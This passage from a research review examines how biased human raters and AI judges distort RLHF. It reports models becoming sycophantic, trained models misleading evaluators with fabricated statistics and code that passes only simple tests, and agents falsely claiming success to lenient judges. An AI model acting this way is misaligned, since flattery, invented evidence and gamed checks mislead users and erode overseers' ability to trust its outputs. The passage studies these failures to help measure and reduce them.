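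The largest effect of any single feature was only about 6 percentage points, enough to turn an even choice into 56 to 44. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward difference of about 0.24, though optimization can amplify a difference this small. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and raters also favoured truthful responses. These are correlations, and they depend on GPT-4's labels. Users are often right, so where GPT-4 failed to recognize a response as truthful, some of the effect attributed to agreement with the user may have been due to accuracy.

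To separate agreement from accuracy, Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, for example that the sun looks yellow from space. They prepared three responses to each. The first was sycophantic and defended the misconception, and they made it as convincing as they could by using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 samples. The second corrected the user without giving a reason, and the third corrected the user and explained why.

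The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred sycophantic responses to bare corrections 95 percent of the time. This is less serious than it sounds, because a typical bare correction was "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", which gives the user no information. The reward model usually preferred corrections with explanations to sycophantic responses, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45 percent of the time.

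Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic response with an explained correction. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they probably erred because they found a false argument persuasive, not because they enjoyed being agreed with. More labels from similar raters would not fix such errors.

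The effect on trained models was mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on a text depended increasingly on whether the user liked it, and the model more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

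Sharma and colleagues also prompted a policy to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each misconception, and had the reward model pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, 75 percent of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful responses. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

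In tests of five AI assistants from 2023, all five were sycophantic to some degree. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

### Confident wording

Raters also overrate confident writing. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in outputs from several language models and another group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. A policy trained on such ratings would earn more reward by answering every request than by getting its facts right.

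The researchers then instructed the models to write in either an assertive or a cautious, uncertain style, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in both styles, but many more in the assertive one. For factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, the crowdworkers reported rates 5 to 8 percentage points below the researchers' on cautious outputs, and 17 to 22 points below on assertive ones.

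This bias was strong enough to reverse a ranking. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without style instructions. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs, apparently because these were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Satisficing is the more likely explanation for the missed errors, since checking a fact takes far more effort than noticing a tone. Acquiescence can't explain them. The crowdworkers answered yes when they saw an error, so a habit of saying yes would have led them to report too many. Their overall impressions also seem to have influenced their judgments of fact. The crowdworkers marked a response as less factual when Hosking and colleagues paired it with a different prompt, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt.

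The study used the researchers' own labels as the standard, and they concede that these were not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68 across outputs, but better answers may simply sound more assertive. The study also found some evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this result preliminary.

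### A proposal about the rater's state

These studies treat a rater's preferences as stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that preferences may shift with the rater's psychological state. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, perhaps from reading many conversations about abuse or self-harm, come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

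If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability of choosing that response rises by fδ. For example, if strained raters produce a fifth of the labels and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the validating response a reward lead of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

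Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of n and judgments within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judgments is divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These numbers are all illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence that strain has affected preference labels. The mood-like component of acquiescence makes it plausible that a rater's judgments vary over a working day, but passing moods would average out across many raters, so the hypothesis requires a lasting shift that many raters share.

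One of the five predictions is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records on individual raters can check this. Outsiders can check another prediction, that the affected models offer far more validation than normal on prompts about distress but stay close to normal on neutral ones. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may have designed its model to respond that way. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' labels stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, model versions and rating guidelines.

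### Training makes errors harder to see

A rater's error rate may also change as training changes the model's outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this change with 150 hours of human evaluation. People judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

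The researchers used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters on three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task. One model imitated people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the policy received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

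The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had 3 minutes for each reading question, while the students had 10 minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Human judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
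|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly improved. The false positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which problems the model failed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5 percent of reading questions, a higher error rate than random guessing would produce.

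Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the model's outputs after its training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not driven by a few gullible people.

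A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

In the reading task, the untrained model often revealed its errors by switching from defending one answer to defending the other, or by citing evidence that made no sense. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers, selected misleading fragments of the passage, and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

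Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed an evaluator's first test, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even when they failed more of the full set. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, which these programs tended to pass. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

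None of this requires an intention to deceive. Some wrong outputs scored well because human evaluators, or a reward that imitated their judgments, did not detect the errors, and PPO reinforced those outputs.

### How far the result extends

The time limits affected the measurement more than the training. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour, so an evaluator with three minutes could only search the passage for support. With more time, people would surely have caught more errors. But the judgments behind the task-specific reward model came from people who had worked without a time limit, and the policy trained with that model still became more misleading. Many real ratings are also hasty. Wen and colleagues note that public feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison.

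The small size of the models also matters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, sounding right may be easier than solving a hard problem, while a stronger model might gain reward by being correct more often. The control experiment partly addresses this, because the same models became more accurate when the reward was accurate. It does not show whether the false positive rate would rise as much in a larger model, which could gain less from misleading evaluators but could also be better at it.

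The choice of reward is a more serious problem for the programming result. Rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests encourages programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones, and a developer with the full set of tests would have used them all. The researchers defend the choice by noting that this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between two people, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. The reward was therefore a fair imitation of a human evaluator, but the researchers built it around a known weakness. The reading results don't have this problem, since both reward models learned from ordinary human judgments.

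The study covers only two tasks and only judgements of whether an output is right or wrong. More detailed feedback might be more reliable. The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than chance.

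### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users were the evaluators in the most prominent case of evaluator bias reaching the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

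OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

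ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings have more reason to favour agreement than the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. The crowdworkers compared replies to someone else, whereas users rate replies to their own questions and may well enjoy hearing that they are right. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, but it described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the signal probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

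The update did generally well in the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users. But these tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rewarded flattery in training, they would reward it in these tests too, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved.

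The only warning came from some of the company's expert testers, who had talked to the model and said that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company released the update because its numbers were favourable, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and train the model explicitly against sycophancy. In its second, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed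 to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

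## AI evaluators: acquiescence, leniency and other biases

The first large test of whether AI models learn the human tendency to agree from human writing found that they lean toward "no". When researchers use similar models as graders, however, the models usually err by accepting too much. Both findings can hold because a question's wording and the quality of the work it asks about affect a verdict in different ways.

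### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

Braun (*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) asked five models classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

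An acquiescent model should choose "valid" more often when the question is in yes/no form. In English, all five models did the reverse, giving answers equivalent to the second option ("void" in this example) between 31 and 203 percent more often. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but answered "no" to 2,145 of the yes/no versions. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers to the "disagree" question, although "no" there means that the model agrees. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it implies. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

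The English result is weaker than it looks, because the neutral question always listed first the option that later became "yes", and a preference for the first option would produce the same change. For the "disagree" question, Braun also compared "no" answers with neutral choices of the second option, although "no" corresponds to the first option there. Survey researchers would instead pair each question with its reverse. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", so half of its answers are "no". In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o answered "no" 51 percent of the time, while the other four models leaned toward "yes", answering "no" only 35 to 40 percent of the time.

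Newer studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean toward "no" in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1.

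Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". Scores ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. Small changes in wording could reverse a model's lean. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5 percent of questions phrased with "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5 percent of the same questions phrased with "not correct" or "not valid". People often use phrases like "is it not correct that" to invite agreement, which may explain the difference. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results describe quick answers.

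A yes/no answer combines a word, a position in the list of options, and a verdict on the claim. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. It tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a strong bias toward the word "no" (−0.70) but almost none toward either verdict (+0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias toward either word (−0.03) but tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42), and more reasoning reduced this tendency to +0.22. This is acquiescence in the strict sense, and a test that only reversed yes/no questions would have missed it.

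### Accepting wrong work

Results from grading studies are more consistent. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs from high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labeling the feedback from six of the models, marking it invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program.

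Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate for invalid feedback, at 53.5 percent, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, at 83.8 percent. Ordinary accuracy hides the failure to catch invalid feedback because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5 percent of the time.

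Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) published an early estimate of leniency in *Judging the Judges*. They had models grade short answers to trivia questions against reference answers. In their statistical model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it ignores the answer's quality and marks it correct with probability P₊, which they call leniency bias. An unbiased judge would have a P₊ of 0.5. They estimated P₊ at 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. JudgeLM-7B, which was fine-tuned for judging, was a strict exception at 0.19.

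Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. The test used 1,019 recorded attempts, 43 percent of which human annotators had labeled successful. The judges wrongly accepted failed attempts three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Failures were somewhat more common in the data, but not nearly enough to explain this ratio.

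| Judge | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

Every model family included lenient evaluators, but not every model was lenient, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was strict. The hard subset consists mostly of attempts that the human annotators had disagreed on. In many of its failed attempts, the agent ends by claiming a success it didn't achieve.

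The judges relied heavily on such announcements. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, 22.7 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 7 percent when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. A confident written account could therefore outweigh the evidence in the screenshots.

Judges of plain question answering also accept many wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges accepted between 18 and 55 percent of wrong answers at their default threshold. For some judges, the threshold had to be at least 0.97 to limit acceptance to 35 percent of all answers. At that level, a judge usually rejects answers that it rates as probably correct, so the higher threshold does not separate wrong answers from correct ones very well.

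Stricter instructions can have a similar drawback. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. A longer prompt lowered this share from 82.6 to 28.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because the judge wrongly rejected 54 good answers instead of 4. It also wrongly accepted 22 bad answers, up from 19, so its total errors rose from 23 to 76. The same change worked better for GPT-5.5, where wrong acceptances fell from 31 to 18 and wrong rejections rose from 7 to 18.

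Some AI judges are stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with access to official answers to legal questions wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9 percent. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but left out details. Leniency is common, but it depends on the judge, the task and the reference material.

### Why the two biases can differ

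Most of the grading studies asked for labels other than "yes" and "no", so a bias toward the word "no" could not have affected those verdicts. Thakur and colleagues' judges answered "correct" or "incorrect", Jain and colleagues' "valid" or "invalid", and Sun and colleagues' "success" or "fail".

Even when a grader answers "yes" or "no", a bias toward either answer matters mainly in close cases. Huang found that a model's answers to a question and its reverse differed most when the model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all when it clearly favoured one side. A grader that misses an error often clearly favours "yes". If it gives a flawed answer a 95 percent chance of being correct (log-odds of about 3), a bias of one log-odds unit toward "no" lowers the chance of a "yes" to 88 percent, so the flawed answer still usually passes.

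A bias toward answering "no" makes a grader stricter only when "no" means rejecting the output. If the question is whether the output contains errors, "no" means accepting it, so the same bias makes the grader more lenient. A grader that misses an error accepts the output under either wording.

A tendency to affirm the proposed verdict, as in GPT-5.6-Luna, could make a grader more lenient when it has to confirm that an output is good. Huang tested only moral dilemmas, so how much this tendency contributes to grading errors is unknown.

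### What leniency does to the reward

If a share q of a policy's outputs is good, the share that passes follows from the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{pass rate} = q\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + q\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward equals the pass rate. When the share of good outputs rises, the average reward rises by only TPR − FPR times as much, where TPR is the fraction of good outputs the judge accepts and FPR is the fraction of bad outputs it accepts. For a judge that accepts 96 percent of good outputs and catches only 25 percent of bad ones, this factor is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. If the share of good outputs rises from 50 to 60 percent, the pass rate rises only from 85.5 to 87.6 percent. Measuring that improvement as precisely as with a perfect judge would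 take about 11 times as many graded outputs.

The slope is still positive, so better policies receive higher rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that after GRPO rescales the rewards, the average advantage of a good output over a bad one is (TPR − FPR)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail rewards. With half the outputs good, that is about 0.6 for the lenient judge and 2 for a perfect one. In their theory, training improves the policy whenever TPR exceeds FPR, though more slowly than with a perfect judge, and makes it worse when FPR exceeds TPR. They corrupted the rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and the change from rising to falling accuracy came at the predicted point, where TPR equals FPR.

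Leniency alone doesn't determine the slope. In Thakur and colleagues' model, TPR is P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊ and FPR is (1 − P_c)P₊, so subtracting FPR from TPR cancels the leniency term P₊ and leaves a slope of P_c. By this measure, Llama 2 70B (leniency 0.99, slope 0.66) and JudgeLM-7B (leniency 0.19, slope 0.68) give almost equally useful rewards, although the first is very lenient and the second very strict.

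Real judges accept some kinds of bad output more often than others, contrary to the assumption made so far. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3 percent of trivia answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9 percent of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" without a number. A policy trained on its verdicts could gain reward by replacing specific wrong answers with vague ones.

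Selective leniency can cause reward to rise as quality falls. Suppose two hypothetical judges both accept 96 percent of good outputs. The first accepts 75 percent of all bad outputs, while the second accepts 60 percent of plainly bad outputs and 90 percent of polished bad ones. Initially, half of the policy's outputs are good and the bad ones are evenly split between the two kinds, so both judges have the same false positive rate.

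| Policy | Good | Bad, plain | Bad, polished | Pass rate, uniform judge | Pass rate, selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| More accurate policy | 60% | 20% | 20% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| More polished policy | 40% | 0% | 60% | 83.4% | 92.4% |

The more polished policy produces the fewest good outputs. The uniform judge correctly gives it the lowest score, but the selective judge gives it the highest. Even then, the selective judge's TPR (0.96) is above its FPR (0.90), so checking only that the difference is positive would not reveal the problem. Developers need to know the false positive rate for each kind of error that the policy could learn to produce. The effect of training policies against lenient judges has to be determined separately, by experiment.

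### Length, position, confidence and self-preference

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for twelve such biases using the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared. For stylistic biases, they had a language model add a feature, such as a confident tone, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. They measured each bias as the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

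| Judge | Length | Position | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 30.8% | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | – | 6.3% | 13.7% |

Skywork is a reward model that scores each answer separately, so position bias does not apply to it. Its low figures show that reward models are not necessarily more biased than prompted judges. By contrast, a confident tone reversed two-thirds of the correct verdicts from Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging. High accuracy on the original pairs did not guarantee resistance to bias. Two reward models with 83 percent accuracy differed by a factor of two in overall sensitivity to bias.

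These figures probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts would change anyway. Across all twelve tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. For Auto-J-13B, a weaker judge, the counts were 1,149 and 201, which is much clearer evidence of systematic bias.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for random changes in judges' verdicts by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that occurred on repetition. They also tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 percent of these judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 percent for GPT-4o. All five newer judges penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo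 had rewarded, but they were no less sensitive to emotional tone than the older judges.

An AI judge that penalizes padding makes errors when the better answer is the padded one. Many benchmarks add padding only to the worse answer, so such a judge looks robust on them. A policy trained with this judge might learn to leave out useful detail.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. At the median, these cost 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, which makes them attractive for training. All eight had a position bias. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. On roughly a fifth of the prompts in several tests, an irrelevant cue moved the probability by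 more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. This shift is harmless if only the verdict counts, but it biases the reward if developers use the probability as a score.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure because the judge's own answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. Neither hiding which model wrote each answer nor changing the rubric reduced the effect much.

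*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a stricter test, checking whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more than similarly wrong answers from a comparable model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this line of work attributes about 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The medical result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since a judge that holds a mistaken view will rate any answer expressing that view highly, whichever model wrote it. The distinction between self-preference and shared mistakes may matter little in training. If the judge and the policy are versions of the same model, they probably share many mistakes, which the judge will reward even if it doesn't prefer its own work.

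### Whether voting helps

A majority vote among several judges can worsen a bias they share. Suppose 14 judges make independent errors and each accepts 75 percent of invalid outputs. A vote that requires eight approvals would accept 96 percent of those outputs, because each judge is more likely to accept an invalid output than to reject it.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9 percent of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5 percent of valid feedback. They also used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. After they repaired missing verdicts, the largest error in these estimates was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with the majority vote. They needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

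The veto improves these estimates more than it would improve a reward. When 92.5 percent of the feedback is valid, the veto wrongly rejects about 4 percent of all items and wrongly accepts about 5 percent. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but each would still give an individual output the wrong reward. The slope, TPR − FPR, is about 0.26 with the veto, not far above the 0.21 of the single lenient judge in the earlier example.

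Other studies also find that judges share many errors. In OSReward, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point and cost several times as much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of typed decision models and 2026 language-model judges on largely the same prompts.

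The judges' disagreements contain some useful information, since at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99 percent of the attempts in OSReward. Voting does not identify which judge is correct, so Sun and colleagues used agreement as a filter instead when they built training data for their own reward model. They kept only attempts on which strong judges nearly all agreed and discarded the rest, about 15 percent. This removes many doubtful labels but not the errors that all the judges make.

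## How optimization amplifies a small preference for agreement

Raters' preference for agreement is small. In the comparisons Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how optimization can turn a preference of this size into a large change in behaviour.

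The analysis covers prompts in which a user states or implies a false belief. The possible outputs are either agreeing answers, which endorse the belief, or correcting answers, which do not. A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of giving an agreeing answer to such prompts. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum.

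### From labels to reward

Raters who compare two agreeing answers reveal which one they like better, but not whether they like agreement. The same goes for two correcting answers. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, bears on whether the reward will favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarize the raters' bias on a prompt x by the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

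Here y₁ is a random agreeing answer from the starting policy and y₀ is a random correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. If the raters' choices follow that formula, B(x) is exactly the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers.

Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers are mildly wrong and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent endorse something outrageous and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall. In log-odds, a 60 percent chance of winning is +0.41 and a 1 percent chance is −4.60, so the weighted average is about −0.09. The outrageous answers need very low rewards to account for their near-certain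 losses, and those rewards pull the mean for agreeing answers below that of the corrections.

Real choices rarely follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also proved a bound on how poor the fit can be before the sign of the reward gap is in doubt. If all actual and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10 and 90 percent, a B of 0.41 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

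The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same question. Balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove this bias.

### From reward to behaviour

In Shapira and colleagues' notation, β is the optimization strength, which is the inverse of the KL penalty weight that earlier formulas called β. A strength of 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1. In this notation, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is as follows, where the normalizer Z makes the probabilities sum to 1:

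$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Let g be any numerical feature of an output, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The average of g under the optimized policy is the starting policy's average of g·exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g gives the covariance theorem:

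$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight among the starting policy's outputs. The reward model does not have to respond to the behaviour itself. If agreeing answers happen to be better written, and the reward model gives higher scores to good writing, the covariance is still positive.

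For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change simplifies to

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among those outputs, and m₀ is its average among the rest.

When optimization is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. Stronger optimization puts more weight on each group's highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction, so the gap in mean reward can be a poor guide to its effect. In the example with the outrageous answers, the mean rewards favour correction, but agreement stays below its starting level only up to a strength of about 0.1. Beyond that, the mildly wrong answers, which outscore the corrections, gain more than the outrageous ones lose. At a strength of 5, a policy that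 began by agreeing 30 percent of the time would agree about 75 percent of the time.

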